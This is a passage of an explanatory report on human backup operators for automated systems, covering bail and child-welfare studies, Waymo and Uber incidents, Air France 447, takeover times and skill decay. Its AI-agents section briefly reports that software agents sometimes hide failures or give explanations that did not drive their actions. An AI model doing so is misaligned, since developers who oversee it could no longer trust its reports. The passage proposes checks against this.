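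The tool miscalculated some information about families' previous contact with child welfare services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen. Their paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), reports that call screeners were very good at identifying cases the tool had scored too low, and were more likely to send a social worker to investigate them.

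The social workers' later decisions suggest that the screeners were often right. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 but the true score was higher, social workers accepted for services more than half of the families that screeners sent for investigation. Across all investigated calls, social workers accepted 18% for services before the tool was introduced and 21% afterwards. The share that led to no services fell from 63% to 56%, and the rest involved families who already had an open case.

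The before-and-after figures have no control group, so other changes at the agency could explain them. A social worker's decision to open a case is an imperfect sign that a child was in danger. Comparing the shown and corrected scores is more useful because it covers cases where the shown score was wrong, which studies of average accuracy leave out.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), which summarises the study, notes that the screeners could look up the correct family history in the county's data systems. This gave them something close to a "broken leg", a decisive fact that is available to the operator but missing from the system's calculation.

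### Combining people and AI

Many more experiments have compared people alone, AI systems alone and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 of these experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

On these measures of performance, people with AI help did better on average than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse, by 0.23, than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

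The average combines opposite results, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI did better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One experiment in the analysis shows both results. It used the same design for two tasks, and its AI was 73% accurate on each. People classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was four points below the AI alone.

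Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, while people who are bad at it sometimes follow the AI when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. This is plausible, but the pooled data do not test it directly.

In a study published in 2023, Agarwal and colleagues had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. Singh and colleagues report that the predictions did not improve accuracy on average, because radiologists gave them too little weight and combined them poorly with their own information. Information about the patient's background did improve accuracy.

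Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians a set of diagnostic cases in a randomised trial published in 2024. Half could use the language model GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, and their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others. Access to GPT-4 barely raised the physicians' scores, even though GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

One possible explanation is that people misjudge how much the AI's opinion adds to their own. A radiologist and an AI system that look at the same image share most of their evidence, so their agreement should not count as two independent opinions. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that AI advice can worsen people's decisions if they treat overlapping evidence as independent. It also concludes that the case for keeping a person involved depends on both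 this overlap and the AI's capability.

### Newer systems

The AI systems in those experiments are now out of date. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the 2024 meta-analysis mostly covers simple classifiers and may not describe work with current models.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) later repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, combining 420 papers. People with AI help again did better than people working alone, this time by 0.53, but they did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone, by 0.35. This gap is larger than the earlier 0.23, but the margins of error overlap widely, so it is safer to say that the problem has persisted than that it has grown.

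Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis included the AI working alone, and the loss of 0.35 is based on those. AI agents also searched for studies, screened them and extracted the data, and the human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the old and new analyses cover almost entirely different studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. This is encouraging for backup operators, because an operator who takes only the cases the system cannot handle is also dividing the work. In the 2024 analysis, people had the final say in more than 95% of the systems, and only three experiments divided the work in advance. The researchers stress that the update's analysis of divided work is exploratory, since experiments that split tasks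 may differ from the rest in other ways.

As AI systems improve, fewer people will outperform them on average. In a 2025 study that Margondai and colleagues describe, a system built from several language models correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The comparison disadvantaged the physicians, who were generalists working without search engines or colleagues, and it came from researchers connected with the system's maker. But even if the system also won a fairer test, the averages would not show how well the physicians would do on the cases the system got wrong.

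### Where people helped

People improved on the system mainly where they had relevant information that it lacked, or where they were already better at the task. The Allegheny screeners had correct family records. The best bail judges seem to have used facts about defendants that the algorithm didn't, and the people classifying birds were more accurate than the software.

Extra information was not enough, though, because the weaker judges also knew things the algorithm didn't and used them badly. An employer should be able to name the information that gives an operator an advantage and check that the operator uses it. "Experience" is too vague, because years on the bench did not separate the good judges from the bad. If the operator sees only what the system sees, the employer needs direct evidence that people interpret that information better in the cases where the system fails.

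All these studies involved people who made such decisions regularly or had just practised them for an experiment, so the results may overstate how well backup operators would perform if their skills had faded from lack of practice.

### The school bus in Austin

Sending hard cases to a person does not help if the person gives the wrong answer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes an example in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

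At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, its two stop arms were out and the road had no central divider, so Texas law required drivers to stop. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way in clear daylight, was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

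The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another vehicle passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered no. The car drove on past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them ordinary passenger vehicles, and there was no crash.

The software was right to stop and to ask for help with a case that needed care. The agent's answer was a wrongful intervention if the car would otherwise have stayed where it was, but that is less certain than it looks. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a month earlier, Waymo had acknowledged that before a software update its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then moved off too early. The updated car might have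 waited, or it might have made the same mistake without the agent's answer.

The NTSB has not explained why the agent said no. The agent may have had a poor view, too little time or a misleading sense that such questions are usually false alarms. Each would call for a different remedy. One wrong answer is also not enough to show how often agents get this question right. To find that out, Waymo or a regulator would have to check a large sample of answers against the video, including those that caused no trouble.

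The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, so a final report is likely in early 2027 (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). The agency is also investigating a similar event in Austin on 25 March (Audacy, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

NHTSA opened its inquiry into the vehicles and their software in October 2025. That December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for an update it said it had finished installing in November. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had counted happened after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the agency will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo says it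 has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. Neither inquiry has reached a conclusion.

### Running a comparison test

An organisation can test its own operators without waiting for a federal investigation. It needs a set of the system's real failures, a larger set of its sound decisions and a way to present both to operators as they would appear on the job.

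The failures should come from incident reports, complaints and audits of the current version of the system. Failures that an update has fixed are weak evidence about the ones that remain. For each case, somebody has to establish the right answer, either from what happened later or by asking experts who have plenty of time and will not take the test. If the experts cannot agree, the case is unsuitable for scoring.

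Sound cases matter as much as failures, because an operator tested only on failures could get a perfect score for noticing trouble by objecting to everything. The sound cases should also come from the stream the operator will face. For a remote assistant, these are cases in which the software asked for help it did not need, which are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones. For a safety driver, they are stretches of normal driving.

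People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 experiment on visual search, Wolfe and colleagues found that participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A test in which half the cases are failures will therefore overstate how well a watching operator performs. Long sessions with few failures are more realistic. If the organisation cannot run them, it should at least keep the proportion of failures secret from the operator and treat the result as an upper estimate of the operator's performance.

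Operators must not know the answers in advance, so the organisation should remove any sign of how a case ended and exclude anyone who handled the original incident or read about it. Operators should see the screens they would have had at the time, with the same gaps and delays. They should also face the real time limit, so a correct answer that arrives after the harm would have occurred counts as a failure to correct.

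The scorer then counts two kinds of error separately: failures that the operator did not correct in time, and sound decisions that the operator made worse. A single accuracy figure would not distinguish them. The scorer should also record when an operator notices a failure but picks the wrong remedy, since that calls for different training than missing the failure.

Suppose that operators correct 30 of 50 failures. Their estimated success rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 46% to 72%, so an employer who needs a rate of at least 50% cannot be confident that they meet it. If they corrected 120 of 200 failures, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%. These intervals assume that the cases are independent. Fifty versions of the same fault would provide much less information than fifty independent failures.

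Wrongful interventions are harder to measure because even a low rate can matter. If operators wrongly intervene in none of 300 sound cases, their true error rate could still be about 1%. To show that it is below one in 2,000, they would need to handle about 6,000 sound cases without a mistake. Few organisations can run a test that large. The rest can have experts review a random sample of live interventions, or limit operators to actions that do little harm if mistaken.

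The employer should then apply the two error rates to the real mix of cases. For example, operators might correct 60% of failures and spoil 1% of sound decisions. If they watch a million decisions that contain 1,000 failures, they correct 600 and spoil 9,990 sound decisions. If the system instead sends them 5,000 doubtful cases that contain 800 of the failures, they correct 480 and spoil 42 sound decisions. They correct fewer failures but introduce over 99% fewer new errors.

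An organisation can use the same cases to judge alternatives, such as a newer version of the software, a second model, or a rule that stops the system whenever its confidence is low. The current software will do very badly on these cases because they were chosen from its failures, so the organisation should also test a new version on a fresh sample of ordinary cases.

Results for a whole team can hide large differences between its members, as the bail study showed. Assigning cases at random allows a fair comparison between operators, although 50 failures each will reveal only large differences. Operators should also see their own results afterwards, because the test may be the only place where they can learn which of their suspicions to trust. Theoretical work by de Véricourt and Gürkan, which Singh and colleagues cite, suggests that people who supervise AI output may never learn whether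 that output is better than their own judgement.

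## Handing control over in time

An operator who makes the right choice too late still fails. The handover is the transfer of control from the system to the person, and it lasts from the first sign of trouble until the person takes effective action. If a driver needs five seconds to respond, a car moving at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) on a motorway travels 150 metres before the driver does anything. Hard braking then takes about another 64 metres to stop the car.

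### From the first sign to the first action

Automatic controls often compensate for a fault as it grows, which can hide the problem and delay the handover. An autopilot can hold an aircraft level while ice builds up on the wings, and the pilot may learn of the ice only when the autopilot reaches its limit and disconnects. A display showing how much the autopilot is correcting would warn the pilot earlier.

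The designer also has to decide when to raise an alert. A more sensitive alarm gives the operator more time to respond, but it also produces more false alarms, and people learn to ignore it. One compromise is a quiet early notice followed by an urgent warning. Sound or vibration will reach someone who is looking elsewhere, while a message on a screen may not.

People respond slowly if they are absorbed in something else, and even more slowly if they are asleep, like the resting pilot in EASA's study. A carmaker that lets drivers watch films can help them respond sooner by limiting the films to the car's own screen, which, unlike a phone, it can switch off when the alert sounds.

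Next, the operator has to work out what the system was doing, what it has already tried and which readings are unreliable. This is harder when a dozen alarms go off at once. A short summary and a record of the last few minutes help, provided the system stores them before it fails.

Operators choose an action fastest when one response is safe in nearly every case, such as holding a steady course while diagnosing the fault. They can learn that response in advance. Crews also need a fixed way to say who has control, since two people may each assume the other is acting.

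Finally, the operator needs working access to the controls. At NATS, the on-call engineer had trouble logging in and then had to travel to the building, which took far longer than a person takes to react. Regular tests of logins and remote connections can prevent some of that delay.

The system can also make the situation less urgent while the person prepares to take over. A car that slows from 30 to 15 metres a second doubles the time before it reaches a fixed obstacle.

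### Attention and situation awareness

The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited comes from work by the psychologist Norman Mackworth in the 1940s. He asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and did only slightly worse after that. A control room should therefore be able to prevent much of the loss by changing watchers every half hour, but someone alone in a car has no one to take over.

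A person can look at the right screen and still not understand the situation. Psychologists define situation awareness as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Endsley and Kiris tested how automation affects it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from experts. The system's role varied by group, from offering advice to making every decision itself. The system then failed, and participants had to decide alone.

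In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who had relied on automation took longer to decide after it failed than people who had worked by hand. They had perceived the basic facts about as well but understood them less well, and their understanding suffered most under full automation. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from working on a problem to passively receiving answers. If they are right, making operators look at the screen more often will not solve the problem, because operators also need to do something with the information.

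A later meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), combined 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. The harm was most likely when automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions.

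An employer could therefore have the software analyse each case and a person make the decision, so that the person is better prepared if the software fails. But the same meta-analysis suggests that this would lose some of automation's benefit in routine operation. A fully autonomous service cannot work this way, so its operators would have to make decisions in another setting, such as regular drills or a share of the live cases.

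### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers resuming control from automation in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from less than a second to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came by sound or vibration. Using a handheld device slowed them down.

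Most of these experiments created an emergency, which makes people hurry. Eriksson and Stanton removed the urgency in a 2017 simulator study. Their 26 participants travelled along a motorway at 70 mph, either watching the road or reading, and took back control when prompted. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 30 metres a second, a car travels 57 metres in the shortest of those times and 771 metres in the longest. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers watching the road and 6.1 for those reading.

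A fast takeover can still be a poor one. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, 32 drivers worked on a tablet until the car warned them of an obstacle either five or seven seconds ahead. Drivers with the shorter warning acted sooner but generally made worse decisions. Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control after automated driving. Researchers usually measure takeover time only up to the first movement of the wheel or pedal, which leaves out most of this recovery.

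UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries apply to cars that can drive themselves in motorway traffic, gives drivers more time than the average in these experiments. After asking the driver to take over, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts a minimal-risk stop. At 30 metres a second, it travels 300 metres in that time. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds.

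Ten seconds is enough for a typical driver to take the wheel, but not for the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's study, or for drivers to regain the stable control that Merat and colleagues measured. The regulation allows for this by requiring the car to keep driving during the request and respond to an imminent collision itself. When a handover is foreseeable, for instance at a motorway exit, the car must request it early enough to stop beforehand if nobody responds. It must also check that the driver is available. A design without these protections would have to give the slowest driver enough time, and that driver may be slower on a real journey than in a takeover experiment.

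### Uber in Tempe, 2018

Uber relied on the operator of its test car in Tempe, Arizona, without any such protections. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on a fixed test route and was travelling at 45 mph. Elaine Herzberg was walking a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was more than 100 metres away.

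The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was crossing. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for its maximum permitted braking to prevent it.

Uber had designed the software to hold back the brakes for one second in such emergencies while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or while the operator took over. Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. It was counting on the operator to act, but the car did not alert her when the pause began. If a crash was unavoidable after the pause, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but not to brake fully just to reduce the force of the impact. The alert came about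 0.2 seconds before the collision.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and back up about one second before it. She began steering 0.02 seconds before the car, travelling at 39 mph, hit and killed Herzberg. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

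It also found that Uber had contributed to her distraction. The company had cut the crew from two people to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a colleague who might have noticed the phone. Uber's rules required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and report unusual events on a tablet. A camera recorded her throughout, but managers rarely reviewed such recordings.

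After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also stopped switching off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, which restored the missing backup. An earlier alert might also have helped, but only if the software had recognised the danger sooner, which it failed to do for more than four seconds.

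### Air France 447, 2009

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 knew at once that the autopilot had disconnected. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the disconnection, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At a cruising altitude of 35,000 feet, ice crystals blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed. According to the final report by France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, the speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

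The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took control within seconds. He pulled the nose up instead of following the standard response to unreliable airspeed, which was to set a known pitch and engine thrust and then work through a checklist. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The nose stayed high as the aircraft stalled and began to fall.

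The speed readings became valid again within about a minute of the disconnection, but by then the crew had a much worse problem than the one that had started the handover. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft had already stalled, and he had to make sense of the readings without having seen how they had changed.

The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data, although the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the Atlantic at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

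The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were in a stall. It cited their surprise when the autopilot disconnected, the breakdown of cooperation between the co-pilots, confusing cockpit indications and a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. More time alone would probably not have saved the aircraft, because the pilots' early actions made the situation harder to understand. A simple, practised first response, such as holding pitch and thrust steady, could have kept the aircraft flying while the crew found the cause.

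Designers can also assume a reaction time that real crews cannot match. When Boeing assessed the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds if the flight-control software MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. If a safety case depends on a reaction time, the company should measure it with ordinary operators who are not expecting the fault, and with all the other alarms the fault would set off.

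### What remote assistants can do

A remote assistant may know nothing about a car's journey until the car sends a request for help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote assistants. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Outsiders therefore cannot estimate the workload accurately. Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the industry, according to *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026).

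Most of the companies said their staff only give advice. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no assistant responds. Similarly, Waymo said in its letter of 17 February that a request goes to an available agent with the right certification, and that the car decides whether to use the advice. It said the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent replies.

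Waymo had about 70 human agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles. About half its agents worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. A US-based response team handled collisions, police and towing. This team could also prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but Waymo said nobody had used this tool outside training.

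Tesla's staff have more power, according to its letter of 26 March. They can suggest a path, change the destination, reboot systems, nudge a car a short distance or, as a last resort, drive it. They can start driving only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system limits them to 10 mph. All of them work in Austin or Palo Alto, but Tesla did not say how many there are.

Network delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote assistance, in which an agent only advises the car. Waymo reported a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A car moving at 10 mph covers about 1.1 metres in 250 milliseconds, which could matter to someone steering it around a pedestrian. An extra tenth of a second makes little difference to an agent who needs several seconds to read a scene and answer a question. Markey's office cites research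 suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that no research or federal standard gives a limit for remote assistance.

The companies also said that their cars would reject dangerous advice. Markey's office doubts this because of the Austin school-bus case, in which a Waymo car drove on after an agent's wrong answer. Letters to a senator are weaker evidence than audited records. Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme in 2025, but the audit checked its practices against an industry guideline and produced no published fallback success rate.

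### The San Francisco power failure

Waymo's backlog in San Francisco began with a fire at an electricity substation on 20 December 2025, which cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm it was safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's utilities regulator that cars making this request wait at the junction until they get an answer.

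Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with the failed signals. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some cars to depots because its own buildings had lost power. Confirmation requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 pm, responses took longer, and some cars stayed stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

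Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo said that ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour caused some of these stops, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. It also said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. These figures suggest that most cars could manage, but they don't include the length of the worst delays, which Waymo declined to disclose at a city hearing.

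*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One person was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Other Waymo cars got in the way of crews at two fires, including the one at the substation. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles from 2 pm to midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service.

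The city cautioned that it could not separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and that its staff had probably recorded only some of the incidents. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of the hearing, says people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times. It also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is probably the number of stops, not vehicles.

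Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. Waymo had several hours' warning that signals were out before the requests surged. A rule to pause the service once a set number of signals had failed or response times had passed a limit could have got cars off the road earlier.

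The outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so extra agents might not have been able to reach every car. Some stalled robotaxis blocked others. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that staff might have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every request separately.

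Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests for help with dark traffic signals. The company can also mark a region as without power, so that cars there request less help and one decision can replace hundreds of identical answers. This should work well for power cuts, but it will not help with an emergency that creates a different question at every junction.

### Why a queue grows suddenly

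A calculation using Waymo's published numbers shows how an increase in requests can overwhelm a team. Suppose all 3,000 vehicles are on the road, each sends one request an hour, and an agent needs one minute to answer. That makes 3,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy 50 agents, so a team of 70 can manage comfortably. If each vehicle sends two requests an hour, the work requires 100 agents, 30 more than the team has.

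The figures below assume that requests arrive at random and that answers take a minute on average, with some shorter and some longer.

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Agents needed to keep up | Result with 70 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Fewer than 1 request in 100 has to wait |
| 1.3 | 65 | About 4 in 10 wait, for 12 seconds on average |
| 2 | 100 | The backlog grows by 1,800 requests an hour |

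With two requests per vehicle, a car that asks for help an hour into the surge joins a queue of 1,800 and waits nearly 26 minutes. If demand then returns to normal, delays continue for another hour and a half because the team has only 20 spare agents to clear the backlog.

Slower answers, like more requests, can make the team fall behind. At one request per vehicle per hour, this happens if the average answer takes longer than 84 seconds. Unfamiliar questions are likely to take longer, so an emergency can increase both the number of requests and the time each one needs.

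In practice, Waymo's vehicles are not all on the road at once. Waymo (2026) also includes its response team in the 70 agents, so fewer may be free for routine questions. The company has not published its request rate or average handling time. With those two figures, a regulator could calculate how large a surge in requests would make the service fail, and require the company to pause before reaching that point. Waymo could also make waiting less harmful by having cars leave the traffic lane, where there is room, before they ask for help.

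### AI agents in software work

AI agents are programs built on language models that carry out many steps by themselves, such as editing files and running commands. Software developers who use them may have to take over a half-finished job. Developers are approvers when an agent asks permission for every action. When it works alone until it gets stuck, they are backup operators and may have seen none of the work so far.

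*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. A developer overseeing an agent must follow its plan, the tools it chooses, the files it changes and the messages it exchanges with other programs. Agents produce this material faster than anyone can read it, and some of it changes or disappears. In research the paper cites, experienced developers took shortcuts by treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

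These shortcuts save time until something goes wrong. The developer has to find out how the agent's actions differed from its plan, in code they did not write and may never have read closely. The agent's explanation may not help, because agents sometimes hide failures or give reasons that did not drive their actions. The developer therefore needs to check the agent's handover summary against a separate log of what it did.

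Unlike a car, a software agent can often stop and wait. Its developer may have an hour to understand the problem, but may still approve the next step without understanding it because of a deadline or the effort of reading. Stopping is also less safe if the agent has already deleted data or changed part of a live system. A designer can reduce this danger by having the agent work on a copy and, before each risky change, save a version it can restore.

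Mitchell and colleagues recommend some measures to help people keep track of an agent's work as it happens. The agent can finish one logical unit of work, show all its changes together and wait for review, which is easier to follow than dozens of separate permission requests. The reviewer can write down their own recommendation before seeing the agent's. Employers can also plant errors in the agent's output to test reviewers, and give those who miss them a break or retraining. Each measure takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

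One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the person is supposed to follow as they happen. This difference is real, but it does not rule out adaptation. Their position paper draws on earlier research and developers' own reports, and does not measure how quickly developers can take over an agent's work or how much the proposed measures would help. An employer could find out by stopping an agent partway through a job without warning and timing how long the developer takes to identify what the agent has changed, what remains to be done and what is unsafe to leave as it is.

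## Finding out how much skill is lost

An operator may handle a takeover badly for reasons other than skill loss. For example, an on-call engineer might misdiagnose a fault in a system that normally diagnoses its own faults. The engineer may once have been good at finding such faults but got worse through lack of practice, which is skill decay. An engineer hired after the system arrived may never have learned to find them. Other engineers may have the skill but accept the system's mistaken diagnosis, or not know that a colleague changed a setting an hour earlier.

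An employer needs to know why an operator performed poorly, because the remedy depends on the cause. A better briefing at handover helps only someone who did not know the current situation. Refresher practice helps someone whose skill has faded, but someone who never had the skill needs the full training. An operator who defers to the system might have to write down a diagnosis before seeing the system's.

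Accident reports can make these causes hard to tell apart. To the extent that the pilots of Air France 447 lacked training in high-altitude manual flying, they had never learned the skill, rather than losing it by relying on the autopilot. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) call this failure to learn a skill "never-skilling" in *AI as Teammate*, a paper on medical training. They also describe "mis-skilling", in which people learn something wrong that passes for competence, for example from an AI system's mistaken explanations.

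### Tests that separate the causes

In the most useful test, operators get a full briefing, time to absorb it and no access to the system's answers. Operators who do well on this test have the skill, so if they failed in a takeover, something else went wrong. To check whether they defer to the system, the tester gives them similar cases with the same briefing but also shows them a wrong answer from the system.

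Operators who do badly alone, even when fully briefed, lack the skill. A test result from before the system arrived can show whether they ever had it. Without such a record, fast progress in a short refresher course suggests that they did, because people usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this in the 1880s with lists of syllables.

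| Cause of the poor takeover | Briefed and working alone | Briefed, but shown a wrong answer | Earlier test without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the current situation | Good | Good | Good |
| Deferred to the system | Good | Poor | Good |
| Lost the skill | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Never learned the skill | Poor | Poor | Poor, or never taken |

Real results will be harder to interpret, since an operator can have several of these problems at once. People whose skills have faded also have good reason to rely on the system. But deference does not always indicate weak skills. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited by Gan and Gan, found that experts also follow incorrect automated advice, and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

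Asking operators how good they are is a poor substitute for testing them. In a 2019 study that Tsim and colleagues describe, 157 first-year medical students examined virtual patients, and at least 95% overestimated how well they had done. Experienced staff may judge their own skill more accurately than beginners do, but an operator who has not faced a failure for two years has little recent evidence to base that judgement on.

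The tester also has to count false alarms. An operator who finds fewer faults than before may have become less able to recognise them, or just more reluctant to report them. Psychologists separate the two with a measure of discrimination called *d′* ("d-prime"):

*d′* = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of sound cases wrongly reported)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an operator used to catch 80% of faults and wrongly reported faults in 10% of sound cases, which gives a *d′* of 2.1. The operator now catches only 60% of faults. If the false alarm rate is still 10%, *d′* has fallen to 1.5, and the operator has become worse at telling faults from sound cases. If the rate has dropped to 3%, *d′* is still 2.1, and the operator has only become less willing to report a fault.

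A manager can correct excess caution about rejecting work much faster than lost skill. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, reviewers who wrongly reject 5% of sound work catch 21.5% of errors. With the same skill, they catch 50.6% if they are willing to reject 20% of sound work.

### How quickly unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur, Bennett, Stanush and McNelly, is the standard summary of research on how skills decline without practice. It combined 189 results from 53 articles and measured the loss in standard deviations. People tested immediately after training had lost almost nothing (0.01), while those who had gone more than a year without practice had lost 1.4. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person after more than a year would score lower than about 92% of people did at the end of training.

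Skill faded more slowly on physical tasks than on mental ones, and more slowly on tasks that demand speed than on those that demand accuracy. Most backup operators depend on the skills that fade faster. For example, an engineer who has to find an unfamiliar fault in a half-working system needs to do mental work accurately.

Researchers also measured less skill loss when people only had to recognise the right answer, or when the test conditions resembled the training. A multiple-choice quiz, or a drill that repeats the training scenario, can therefore make an operator look readier than they are. A fairer drill uses a fault the operator has not seen before and makes them work out what to do.

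The figure of 1.4 is an average over very different tasks, so it is not a reliable forecast for a particular employer. Many retention experiments train people for only hours or days. Someone who has done a job for ten years has practised it far beyond the point of first getting it right, which slows forgetting. Professionals may therefore keep more of their skill than the people in these experiments did, but testing this requires studies of professionals.

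### Pilots

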